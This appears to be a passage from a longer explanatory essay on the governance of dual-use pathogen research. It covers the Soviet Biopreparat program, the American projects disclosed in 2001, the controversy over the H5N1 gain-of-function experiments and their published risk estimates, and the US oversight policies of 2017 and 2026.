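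American and British experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, after long negotiations, and left more suspicious than when they arrived. The visit let them compare what they saw with Pasechnik's account, but it did not settle what the program was for.

The Soviet Union dissolved that December. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, under American pressure, publicly admitted that an offensive program had continued until March of that year. In September Russia agreed to open its military biological facilities to American and British visitors. Leitenberg reports that Russian negotiators then obstructed the talks until they ended in 1996, and that the three main military laboratories were still closed in 2014. Under President Vladimir Putin, Russian officials retracted Yeltsin's admission and said that the Soviet program had been purely defensive.

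Biopreparat's own sites turned out better. American and European aid eventually helped convert them to genuine civilian work, which had previously been only a cover. The aid also gave foreigners regular access to the sites, so they could confirm that the work was now legitimate.

### The American projects disclosed in 2001

The American government also described some of its own secret work as defensive. On 4 September 2001, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) disclosed three projects.

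| Agency | Project | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | A partial copy of a Soviet-designed germ bomb, tested with harmless substances | To learn how well such bombs would work |
| Defense Department | A small production plant in Nevada, built from commercial parts and tested with harmless substances | To see how easily others could build one, and whether anyone could detect it |
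| Defense Intelligence Agency | A plan to make a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described | To test the American vaccine |

Officials said the work was lawful because of its purpose. At a briefing that day, Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said the convention allowed work that was "purely defensive in nature" and small quantities of an agent for study. Clarke also stressed that lawyers, other agencies and Congress had been consulted, according to International Information Programs' *Transcript* (2001). The anthrax work had not started, and the legal reviews so far indicated that it would comply.

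The bomb was the hardest project to defend. A State Department official had argued that the convention's ban on weapons covered even a partial model, whatever the reason for building it. The wording gives this view some support, because the paragraph on microbes and toxins has an exemption for protective purposes and the paragraph on weapons does not. The CIA's lawyers could reply that a model without a fuse, built for a defensive study, was not "designed" for hostile use. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) reports that Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former chief lawyer of the American arms control agency, called the government's reading of the convention a "gross misrepresentation".

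Other critics worried about the precedent. A European official told Brugger that the projects would make it easier for other countries to pass off questionable work as defense, and that the United States would have been the first to object if it had found such work elsewhere. Some officials from President Bill Clinton's administration, which had started the projects, agreed that the United States would have protested.

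The internal reviews also had gaps. Miller and colleagues report that the Pentagon did not tell the White House about the Nevada plant, and that nobody briefed Clinton on any of the projects. Leitenberg adds that the government left the projects out of its annual declarations under the convention. He also reports that an Army laboratory had earlier declined to make the anthrax strain because that might violate the convention.

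The American projects differed from Biopreparat in more than size. Two of them used only harmless substances, and there is no evidence that officials meant to build an arsenal. Officials had also tried safer ways to get the same information. The government asked Russia for a sample of the anthrax strain, and the CIA tried to buy one of the Soviet bombs, but both efforts failed. The dispute was over whether a sincere defensive aim made the work legal, and whether the work was worth the risk of encouraging others. Some of Clinton's aides doubted that the benefits of the bomb project justified its risks, but it went ahead after a review led by a White House lawyer found no treaty violation.

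Weeks before the disclosures, President George W. Bush's administration had rejected a draft agreement that would have required countries to declare certain defensive research sites and open them to international inspectors. Officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason. Clarke denied that the rejection was connected to these projects, but complained that the agreement would have revealed information about American defenses. The concern was reasonable, since a list of what a country is studying can show where it feels vulnerable. But without inspection, other governments had to trust that the work was defensive, as the Soviet Union had asked them to do with Biopreparat.

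James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, thought the research "foolish, but not illegal". He said scientists and the public should have been able to examine it, because openness is evidence of good intentions. The Defense Department gave final approval for the anthrax work in mid-October 2001, when most governments were focused on the attacks of 11 September.

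## 2001 to 2014: Experiments on dangerous viruses and the benefits claimed for them

Secrecy made Biopreparat's peaceful claims hard to check. Ordinary medical research posed a different problem from 2001 on, when several teams of scientists with peaceful aims published results that could also have helped someone make a weapon.

### Three papers and an advisory board

In 2001 Australian scientists who wanted to control mice by making them infertile reported that they had accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed even some vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox. In 2002 a team in New York State announced that it had made infectious poliovirus without starting from a natural sample, which meant that people might be able to recreate a virus after it had been eradicated. In 2005 American scientists reconstructed the influenza virus that had killed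 tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. They wanted to learn why it was so deadly.

After the first two papers, the geneticist Gerald Fink chaired a National Research Council committee on the problem. Its 2004 report, which gave biologists their broad meaning of "dual use", listed seven kinds of experiments that deserved review beforehand, including any that would make a pathogen more transmissible. The committee wanted scientists to do most of the reviewing themselves, with advice from a national board.

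The government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004. The board could give advice but could not stop an experiment or a publication. In 2007 it proposed a system for reviewing dual-use research. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the proposal had still received no official response in late 2011. By then two laboratories had finished experiments of the kind the Fink committee had wanted reviewed in advance.

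### The H5N1 experiments

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that had infected only about 600 people by early 2013. It killed more than half of them, although doctors may have missed many mild cases. It did not spread easily from person to person, and virologists disagreed about whether it ever could.

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each reported a modified virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped fund both teams. Their work was *gain-of-function research*, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most such research is routine and could not start a pandemic.

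*Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that Fouchier told a conference the result was "very bad news" and called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". His openness about the danger suggests that he was not using public health as a cover story.

Three NIH officials defended the work in the Washington Post that December: Francis Collins, the NIH's director; Anthony Fauci, who ran its infectious disease institute; and Gary Nabel, who ran its vaccine research center. They conceded that a dangerous virus might arise in nature by a different route, but argued that the results would help countries prepare for a pandemic and might reveal targets for new drugs. Fauci later said that the benefit of publishing the papers in full "far outweighs the potential risks", according to Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function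 Research* (2024). The officials knew the science well, but they were judging the benefits of research that their own agency had paid for, as the AEC had done with Plowshare.

### The board reverses its advice

In December 2011 the NSABB unanimously advised against publishing either paper in full. It wanted the journals to announce that H5N1 could adapt to mammals but leave out the details that would let others make the virus. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board thought the expected benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of birds did not justify the security risk.

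Under this advice, health officials could still benefit from the main finding, that a pandemic was possible, without learning how to cause one. But looking for the same genetic changes in wild viruses would require the details, so the board also wanted a way to send them privately to people who needed them.

In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) called for full publication. The American government then asked the NSABB to look at revised papers and new evidence, some of it secret. At the end of March the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

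NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the disagreement. The majority thought the viruses in the papers did not appear to be both highly deadly and able to spread through the air, so the information would not help an attacker in the near term. They also saw more clearly how the results could improve surveillance, and worried that withholding them would damage international cooperation on flu. The minority thought Fouchier's virus appeared to be as deadly as the natural strain, and that the paper would directly help someone misuse it. They doubted that wild viruses would evolve the same way as laboratory ones, and warned that focusing too much on the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones. They also thought existing surveillance was too slow to catch a transmissible virus before it spread.

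There was also a practical reason for the reversal. Ken Berns, a member of the board, said that nobody had found a workable way to send the details to the right people abroad and that "no agency was willing to take it on", according to *One Study, Two Paths*. Restricted sharing might in principle have kept some of the benefit without full publication, but no institution existed to manage it. Both papers appeared in 2012.

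### The researchers' pause

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of research for 60 days. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, recounts that they extended the pause and ended it after a year, saying that some countries had met the conditions for resuming and others were close. The pause was a real concession because it delayed their own work, but most of those who decided when to end it were researchers who had a stake in resuming.

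In February 2013 the US health department issued criteria for funding further H5N1 experiments of this kind. One was that no feasible safer method could "address the same scientific question". In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, the epidemiologists Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argued that this criterion was too narrow and that officials should ask whether a safer method could bring the same benefit to public health. Making a virus that spreads between ferrets may be the only way to learn which changes let it do so, but there are many other ways to spend the money if the aim is to reduce deaths in the next pandemic.

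### What the proof was worth

The clearest result of the experiments was that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. The immunologist Arturo Casadevall said in the Los Angeles Times article *Why scientists say we are fighting H5N1 bird flu with one hand* (2024) that before the experiments "we did not know" whether the virus had this capacity. Lipsitch and Inglesby, prominent critics of the work, accepted in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014) that nobody could have proved this definitively without making the virus.

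Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted that the H5N1 finding changed what anyone did, and saw no discernible influence on preparations afterward. Before the experiments, President George W. Bush had already set up a $7.1 billion program to prepare for bird flu, and some countries were stockpiling H5N1 vaccine. One early defense of the research, summarized in virology.ws' *H5N1 facts not fear* (2012), held that the finding showed the need for continued surveillance, vaccines and antiviral drugs. The need was real, but governments had mostly recognized it without the finding. The finding may have made the budgets for these programs easier to defend, which would be a real benefit but hard to trace.

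### Surveillance and the Cambodian outbreak

The best-documented use of the results came in 2013, when H5N1 infected 26 people in Cambodia and killed 14. Viruses from the patients had some of the genetic changes that the experiments had linked to spread between mammals. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent a team, and WHO experts decided to turn one of the Cambodian viruses into a *candidate vaccine virus*, a safe strain that manufacturers can use to make vaccine.

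*Influenza Gain-of-Function Experiments* (Schultz-Cherry, Webby and colleagues, 2014) describes this decision from inside the international flu network. Experts had already proposed a vaccine virus for this group of strains because human cases were rising and the older vaccine viruses were a poor match. The experimental results led them to prioritize it and to choose that strain. The added benefit of the experiments was therefore an earlier start and perhaps a better choice of strain, rather than the vaccine virus itself.

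Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017) followed up the case in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?*. The quick response may have brought a vaccine at least a month closer to market, but a matched vaccine takes at least three to six months to produce, too long to have affected the peak of an epidemic. Investigators later found that the virus had not spread between people and the worrying changes had arisen inside the patients after infection rather than in poultry. Responding was still reasonable, because nobody knew this at the time. One false alarm is weak evidence against the method, but it doesn't count as a success either. Adam and colleagues conclude that the benefits expected from such research "have yet to materialize".

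A list of dangerous mutations can also produce both false alarms and false reassurance, because a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes. When other researchers put the changes from the 2012 papers into more recent H5N1 strains, the viruses did not gain the same ability to attach to human cells. The 2009 pandemic virus lacked a mutation that experts considered an important warning sign.

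Surveillance was also too sparse and too slow for a list of warning signs to be much use. Lipsitch and Galvani counted more than 1,580 reported outbreaks of highly pathogenic bird flu from 2008 to 2013, involving over 5 million birds. Over the same period, a major public database received only about 1,400 H5N1 sequences from birds, and most were more than eight months old when they became available.

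### Vaccines, drugs and safer methods

Other gain-of-function research had clearly helped vaccine production. Schultz-Cherry and colleagues explain that studies going back to the 1970s had found what makes some bird flu viruses deadly to poultry. Scientists used this knowledge to make harmless versions for vaccine factories, and the flu network had prepared 26 H5 vaccine viruses this way. This is a good argument against banning everything called gain-of-function research, but it has little bearing on experiments to make H5N1 spread between mammals, which this vaccine work did not need.

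The case for the ferret experiments themselves is weaker. A vaccine made to match a laboratory virus would protect people only if the next pandemic virus resembled it. Lipsitch and Galvani add that developers had made many, if not all, vaccines without understanding in detail how the virus spreads. In *Pandemic influenza viruses*, the Pasteur Institute virologist Wain-Hobson (2013) argued that the work would neither predict a pandemic nor lead to more effective vaccines.

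Fouchier's team also tested whether existing antiviral drugs worked against the new virus. Such tests are useful when a virus is about to cause a pandemic, but scientists can run them on natural strains from patients and animals without making a more transmissible one. The Los Angeles Times reports that other H5N1 experiments identified possible signs of drug resistance, which laboratories can look for in new samples. Lipsitch told Undark that the disputed H5N1 research had produced no new information for developing countermeasures.

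The epidemiologists Lipsitch and Galvani proposed several safer ways to study how flu adapts to people. Researchers could model viral proteins on computers, experiment on single proteins or on viruses that cannot reproduce, and compare natural viruses from birds and people. Many of these methods are also cheaper, so researchers could examine far more strains. Lipsitch and Galvani admitted that fully understanding transmission would eventually require work with whole viruses, and suggested using seasonal flu strains, to which many people are already immune.

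In 2014 Scientists for Science, a group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka, defended the experiments without relying on any specific benefit. It said that research often has unanticipated results, which makes risks and benefits hard to assess. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that surprises are a reason to do science, but pointed out that the research displaced by these experiments could produce surprises too. In the expression for net value, unexpected discoveries add to B_alt as well as to B, so they favor the dangerous experiment only if there is reason to expect more of them from it than from the research it displaces.

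### How likely was an accident?

Both sides estimated the risk by multiplying the chance that a laboratory worker would catch the virus by the chance that the infection would spread. Lipsitch and his colleagues started from American records for 2004 to 2010, which show four infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, over 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. For ten laboratories working for ten years, the chance of at least one infection is

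1 − (1 − 0.002)^100 = about 18 percent

If an infection had a 10 percent chance of spreading widely, a program of this size would have almost a 2 percent chance of starting a pandemic.

In December 2014, two months after the US government paused new funding for such experiments, Lipsitch and Inglesby added an estimate of deaths. They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38 percent of the world and kill 1 to 60 percent of the people infected. The expected toll was 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Their article gives the low end for a pandemic as 2 million deaths, but its assumptions imply about 17 million, which fits the expected toll of 2,000. They called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it might be wrong in either direction. For example, it might be too high because many laboratories doing this work had extra protection, or too low because some countries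 had weaker standards than the United States.

In January 2015 Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, recalculated the risk for the Rotterdam laboratory and called it negligible.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a laboratory infection | 0.2 percent per laboratory-year | Less than once in a million years |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5 to 60 percent | 0.00025 to 0.003 percent |
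| Combined risk | 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory-year | Less than once in 33 billion years |

Fouchier noted that none of the reported American infections involved a virus, and that workers in Rotterdam handled the virus only in sealed cabinets. He assumed that the cabinets, training and other precautions cut the risk of infection at least tenfold, and then lowered his estimate further to account for vaccination and antiviral drugs. He divided the critics' figure for the chance of spread by 100 because treated workers would shed less virus, by another 100 because the hospital would quarantine them, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets rather than people.

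In their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby called several of these factors arbitrary. Seeing no virus infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 2,044, or 0.15 percent, which is close to their own figure. The precautions can also all fail together. In three then-recent accidents at the CDC, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they wrongly believed it was safe. Vaccinating and quarantining workers in that laboratory does not protect people in the laboratory that receives the material. For Fouchier's total to be right, mistakes of this kind would have to start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years.

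A laboratory with Rotterdam's equipment should be safer than average, so the critics' figure may well be too high for it. Fouchier's figure is much harder to believe because it leaves out the ways such precautions usually fail.

Fouchier also argued that natural flu pandemics had occurred roughly every 30 years, so the next one was far more likely to start in nature than in a laboratory. This is probably true, but it supports the experiments only if they make natural pandemics less likely or less harmful. A pandemic every 30 years is a risk of about 3.3 percent a year. If natural and laboratory pandemics would be equally severe, then by the critics' figures each laboratory-year of this research would have to reduce the expected harm from one year's natural risk by 0.3 to 3 percent to offset its own risk. Almost any benefit would be enough by Fouchier's figures.

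The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the virus was. Fouchier now thought it unlikely to spread efficiently between people, and noted that no ferrets infected through the air had died. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that only six ferrets had caught it this way, too few to rule out a death rate as high as 46 percent. They also argued that his view contradicted the claimed benefits, because if changes that help a virus spread between ferrets do not make it dangerous to people, finding those changes in a wild virus is a poor warning.

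They described a ferret virus with a 25 percent chance of being dangerous to people. The accident risk would fall to a quarter, but three out of four warnings would be false. That weakens the surveillance benefit, though perhaps less than they suggest, because a warning that is right one time in four can be worth having if the response is cheap, such as preparing a vaccine virus. But nobody knew whether the real figure was 25 percent or much lower, because no one had ever identified a pandemic flu strain in advance.

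### The outbreak in American cattle

The surveillance claim had its largest test in 2024, when scientists found H5N1 in American dairy cows. *From bird to cow and beyond* (Geddes, 2025) reports that the virus had spread among cattle for about four months before anyone detected it. A list of dangerous mutations was no use during those months because nobody was looking for the virus in cows.

Once laboratories had samples, they looked for known warning signs. CDC's *Technical Update* (2024) cites the genetic sequences of viruses from the Texas outbreak as evidence that the risk to the public remained low. In January 2025, CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Response* reported that viruses in animals still attached to bird-type receptors and had no significant changes that would help them infect or spread between people.

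An NIH spokesperson told Undark that scientists know which H5N1 mutations are more threatening because of earlier experiments of this kind. Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, said Fouchier and Kawaoka had found different mutations with similar effects in the same viral protein. Researchers now check this protein in new H5N1 viruses, and viruses with such changes get priority for risk assessment and vaccine development. The experiments did help people judge the threat, mainly by giving them a better idea of which part of the virus to check.

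It is less clear how much the experiments helped. Scientists already knew some of the warning signs from earlier research, and the absence of any known spread between people gave the CDC more direct evidence about the risk to the public. When a severely ill patient in Louisiana was found to have a virus with worrying mutations, the CDC concluded that the mutations had probably arisen during the infection, as in Cambodia, and kept its rating of the public risk low. The virologist Angela Rasmussen, quoted by Quartz, wrote that "there's only so much we can predict from these sequence data".

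Officials also had safer sources of information. The CDC and WHO tools for rating pandemic risk include how well a virus spreads between ferrets, according to Belser, Barclay and colleagues in *Ferrets as Models for Influenza Virus Transmission Studies and Pandemic Risk Assessments*. Laboratories can measure this in natural viruses without trying to make them more transmissible. Kawaoka's team did ferret tests with the virus from an infected dairy worker in 2024, and Kawaoka called it "one of the most pathogenic viruses I've ever seen in ferrets", UW–Madison reported. Such tests still involve a dangerous virus, but it already exists outside the laboratory, and the results apply directly to it. CDC (2024) also found that virus from a Michigan patient closely matched two candidate vaccine viruses already available to manufacturers.

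Some virologists think that more gain-of-function research would have helped. Richard Webby, who directs a WHO flu center and was one of the scientists who described the Cambodian decision, told the Los Angeles Times that scientists would have understood the virus better if such work had been more widely accepted. Lipsitch replied that officials mainly needed to know which animals had the virus, who had been exposed and how sick they became, and that they could not learn this from any gain-of-function study. The bioethicist Nicholas Evans thought federal regulators' lack of interest was the larger problem. The four months of undetected spread support Lipsitch and Evans more than Webby, and the Department of Agriculture did not order testing of the nation's milk until December 2024.

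## 2014 to 2026: Official weighing of benefits and risks in pathogen research

Scientists had been arguing about the H5N1 experiments for three years when the US government decided to weigh the benefits and risks formally. On 17 October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories that summer, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make certain viruses more deadly or more transmissible. The pause covered influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two often fatal lung diseases that spread less easily than flu. The White House also asked scientists already doing such work to stop until it had an assessment of the risks.

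When it announced the pause, the U.S. Government (2014) wrote that gain-of-function studies "help define" how pathogens interact with people and "may entail" risks to safety and security. It presented the benefits as facts and the risks as possibilities, although the pause was meant to assess both. Lipsitch called the pause "really excellent news", but many researchers did not know how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*.

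### How Gryphon estimated the risks

The NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland consulting firm, to make the assessment. The contract was for $1.1 million, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Casagrande (2016) presented the results to the NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board, in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. Gryphon had asked how much more risk an altered virus poses than the natural strain, and what benefits the work brings compared with other research. These are the right questions for estimating a counterfactual benefit, and no official review of Plowshare had asked them so directly at the start.

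For accidents, Gryphon multiplied three quantities:

risk = chance of an infection outside containment × chance that the outbreak escapes local control × harm from a global outbreak

Analysts estimated the chance of an infection by tracing how accidents and equipment failures could combine to release a virus. They then simulated how an outbreak would spread, and repeated the calculation many times with different inputs to see how much the answer varied. The table gives some of the results.

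| Virus | Chance of a laboratory infection, relative to seasonal flu | Change that could add significantly to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal flu | 1 | Several, including easier spread and greater deadliness |
| Past pandemic flu (1918, 1957, 1968) | 0.10 | Drug resistance, in countries with large drug stockpiles |
| Bird flu | 0.43, mostly infections of birds | Easier spread between people |
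| SARS | 0.03 | A modest increase in spread |
| MERS | 0.01 | A large increase in spread |

Seasonal flu scores highest partly because laboratories handle it with fewer precautions. Making bird flu spread more easily was the only change that raised its risk, and the disputed ferret experiments were meant to do that. A flu virus that spread like a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 percent of patients would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain.

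However, Casagrande warned that nobody could calculate how fast a virus would spread in a city from how much more easily it spread between caged ferrets. The model could therefore estimate how dangerous a virus with given properties would be, but not whether a particular laboratory virus had those properties. The figures in the table are also relative, so an official who learns that SARS work is 3 percent as likely to cause an infection as seasonal flu work still needs to know how often seasonal flu infects laboratory workers.

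Gryphon estimated the risk from theft and misuse more roughly. It calculated that this risk would match the risk from accidents if someone secretly infected a member of the public with a laboratory virus once every 50 to 200 years. It concluded that such thefts had happened often enough for security to deserve as much attention as safety.

It also found little remaining danger in publishing more about altered flu viruses, because scientists had already published methods for making them. This is a reasonable way to judge one paper, but each dangerous publication then lowers the measured risk of the next, so no single assessment includes the total harm from a series of papers.

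### Benefits described in words

Gryphon's staff collected the published arguments for and against the research, contacted the people who had made them, and interviewed scientists who worked on vaccines, drugs and surveillance. The staff described the benefits mostly in words rather than numbers.

For coronaviruses, they found some gain-of-function methods "critical". Researchers testing a treatment need an animal that gets sick the way people do, and often have to adapt the virus to that animal first. Drug developers need to know how a virus might become resistant to a new drug, and regulators expect them to find out. Developers of live weakened vaccines need to check that the virus cannot become dangerous again. For other purposes, such as studying how coronaviruses move between species, gain-of-function work offered unique benefits, but scientists could also use alternatives.

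These benefit claims are stronger than those for the H5N1 ferret experiments, because each concerns a specific step in making a medicine. They also mostly concern different experiments from the ones that worried Gryphon most. Making a coronavirus spread more easily could greatly increase the risk of a pandemic, but the "critical" uses did not require it, and scientists did not yet have an animal in which to study such spread. In principle, researchers could get much of the benefit without doing the most dangerous experiments. The broad label "gain-of-function" made this easy to miss, both for people who wanted to ban the research and for people who defended all of it.

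The assessment could not produce a net value because it gave numbers for the risks but only verbal descriptions of the benefits. Knowing that an experiment is critical to a drug's development is not enough to estimate how likely the drug is to succeed or how many lives it would save. Gryphon could have assigned numbers to the benefits, but most would have been guesses. Without them, officials had to decide for themselves how much benefit would justify a given risk.

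Another weakness of Gryphon's evidence was that some of it came from people with an interest in the outcome. Only the people who did the work knew details such as how often laboratories infected ferrets, so Gryphon interviewed only them about those details. The AEC staff who supplied the figures for nuclear gas wells had also had an interest in the outcome.

### Selgelid's ethical analysis

The NIH also commissioned an ethical analysis from Michael Selgelid, a bioethicist at Monash University in Australia, who argued that weighing risks against benefits always involves value judgments. Suppose an experiment would probably save a few thousand lives but has a tiny chance of killing millions. Even if they accepted the same figures, someone who maximizes expected lives saved might approve it, while someone who prioritizes avoiding the worst outcome would reject it.

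Selgelid's framework treats the acceptability of research as a matter of degree and sets no single threshold for approval. Research becomes more acceptable the more important its question is, the better its benefits compare with its risks, and the more its organizers have done to reduce and manage those risks. Acceptability also depends on whether the evidence is good, whether the public and other countries have a say, and whether the people who bear the risk share in the benefit. This last condition would have counted against the nuclear harbor near Point Hope. It is also hard for pandemic research to meet, since an escaped virus could reach countries that would be among the last to get a vaccine.

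The framework gave no method for weighing these considerations against each other, so two careful reviewers could still reach opposite decisions. But it made clear that a bigger or better version of Gryphon's study would not have settled the dispute.

In 2016 the NSABB concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. It was concerned about experiments that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent, meaning likely to cause severe disease. According to the board's minutes, Gryphon's report helped it identify these studies and consider alternatives (NSABB, 2016).

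### The 2017 framework

The White House issued guidance in January 2017. In December, the US health department, which oversees the NIH, adopted a framework for reviewing individual projects, and the NIH ended the pause.

The framework had eight criteria. Reviewers had to find that the science was sound, that the pathogen could plausibly cause a future human pandemic, and that the potential benefits justified the potential risks. The laboratory had to be able to work safely and had to plan to share its results responsibly. The research had to be ethically justifiable, and the terms of the grant had to allow continued oversight. Finally, there had to be no feasible, equally effective way to answer the same question at lower risk. This last criterion made reviewers consider alternatives, but it kept the narrow wording that Lipsitch and Galvani had criticized in 2014.

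GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that the NIH had referred only four projects to the review panel by July 2025. Scientists modified three of them or removed parts to make them acceptable, and the fourth received no funding. For two of the four, the panel recommended changes that would increase the benefits and reduce the risks, but found no safer way to answer the researchers' question. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine that criticized the oversight as weak, instead reports that the panel let almost all projects proceed without modification. GAO's account is probably more reliable because it draws on the department's descriptions of each case.

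Over roughly the same period, the NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving pathogens and toxins covered by a separate policy on dual-use research. Most of these would not have qualified for the panel's review because the two policies had different scopes, but outsiders could not easily check the NIH's decisions about which ones did. A committee at the NIH institute that funded much of the work decided which proposals needed review. It could also let scientists avoid the review by changing a proposal, so the framework may have prevented some risky experiments without any public record.

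The arrangement posed less of a conflict of interest than the AEC's, because the panel sat in the parent department rather than in the agency that wanted to fund the research. But the panel could review only the projects that the funding agency referred to it. In 2023 GAO recommended clearer standards for referring projects and more public information about the panel's reviews. The health department had not acted on either recommendation by December 2025.

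### What the pandemic changed

The NSABB began to reconsider the rules in January 2020, then stopped because of COVID-19. The pandemic gave the board a new reason to expand the rules. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) point out that the virus killed only a tiny fraction of the people it infected but spread so widely that it killed millions. A rule limited to highly virulent pathogens might not have covered a laboratory virus of this kind. In January 2023 the board recommended that the government review experiments on a broader set of pathogens.

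The unresolved dispute over the pandemic's origin also influenced policy. American money had supported experiments with bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak began. The viruses in those experiments were only distantly related to the pandemic virus, but the NIH had never sent the work to the department's panel. GAO found no source that definitely attributed an outbreak or pandemic to gain-of-function research, though some sources considered a laboratory origin possible. That possibility made members of Congress take the risk of an accident more seriously and trust the NIH's judgment of its own grants less.

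In May 2024 the White House published a policy that combined the rules for pandemic pathogens with those for other dual-use research. It covered more experiments than before but was narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Work on extinct pathogens would get the strictest scrutiny, and the rules gave more attention to threats to crops and animals. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus, praising its clarity but regretting that the public would not get details of the risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller 2024). The funding agencies would still decide which experiments needed the stricter review.

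The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it, and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. In June the NIH told institutions that the term meant research that alters a disease-causing agent by "enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility", as quoted in the University of Maine's *New NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025). Officials were supposed to finish the replacement within 120 days but took more than fourteen months.

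### The 2026 policy

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for work on any biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine's protection against it
- making it resistant to useful drugs or harder to detect
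- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent

The ban applies only if the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences". According to a footnote, officials should weigh these consequences against any contribution to new drugs or vaccines. The policy therefore depends on someone's judgment of harms and benefits, although it looks like a flat prohibition.

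If a project might produce one of the seven outcomes, the scientist and a committee at their institution must write an assessment of its risks and benefits. A single government-wide board then reviews it. The board is meant to confirm that the project is not banned research, so a plan for doing banned research more safely does not qualify. In an emergency, or for work critical to national security, senior officials can ask for a faster review if the potential benefits exceed the risks.

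| | 2017 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects projects for review | The funding agency | Scientists and their institutions, with checks by the funding agency and audits by the new board |
| Who weighs benefits and risks | A panel in the health department | Scientists and their institutions, then the new board |
| Who makes the funding decision | The funding agency | The funding agency, after the board's recommendation |
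| Duty to consider safer methods | Yes, for the same scientific question | No explicit duty |
| Public information | Short descriptions of reviewed projects | Names of board members and an annual report |

The new board is more independent than the old panel. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and each year it may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists said their work raised no concern. The power to audit addresses the main weakness of the 2017 framework, under which the panel saw only what the NIH sent. But the funding agencies set up the board, and it can only make recommendations. In March 2025, members of Congress had introduced bills to create an independent board by law, which a later administration could not have abolished on its own.

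Dropping the test for alternatives is a step backward. The board will write its own criteria and may choose to ask about safer methods, but the policy does not require it to. For research that falls just short of the ban, asking about safer methods is the most likely way to learn whether the extra risk brings any extra benefit.

The policy gave the government 90 days to set up the board. One passage gives funding agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, which suggests some haste in the drafting, even though the policy took so long to appear. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November 2026 as the planned start. In September the projects that the NIH had flagged in 2025 were still on hold, and according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, they would stay paused until the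 agency set its own requirements.

### Useful work that the rules may have stopped

The pause affected 40 projects, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report in *Science*. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat with antibiotics, so scientists don't usually consider it a likely cause of a sudden, dangerous outbreak. Some of the others studied human antibodies against deadly viruses and did not use the viruses directly. The NIH later paused at least several more projects.

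The antibody projects are the clearest examples of the rule being too broad, since an experiment without a pathogen cannot release one. The tuberculosis cases are less clear. Making the bacterium resistant to the main antibiotics would remove the reason for calling it manageable. But scientists also study resistance to learn how long a new drug will work and how to combine it with others. A reviewer would need to know a project's drug, strain and precautions before deciding whether it was dangerous.

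The 2026 wording broadens this problem. Gryphon had found that testing how coronaviruses escape new drugs, and adapting them to laboratory animals, were critical to developing treatments. Drug resistance and a change of host are both banned outcomes. Such work can continue only if reviewers decide that it could not have serious consequences for society, or that its benefits outweigh them. If they are cautious, the ban could remove some of the best-supported benefits of gain-of-function research along with the most doubtful ones.

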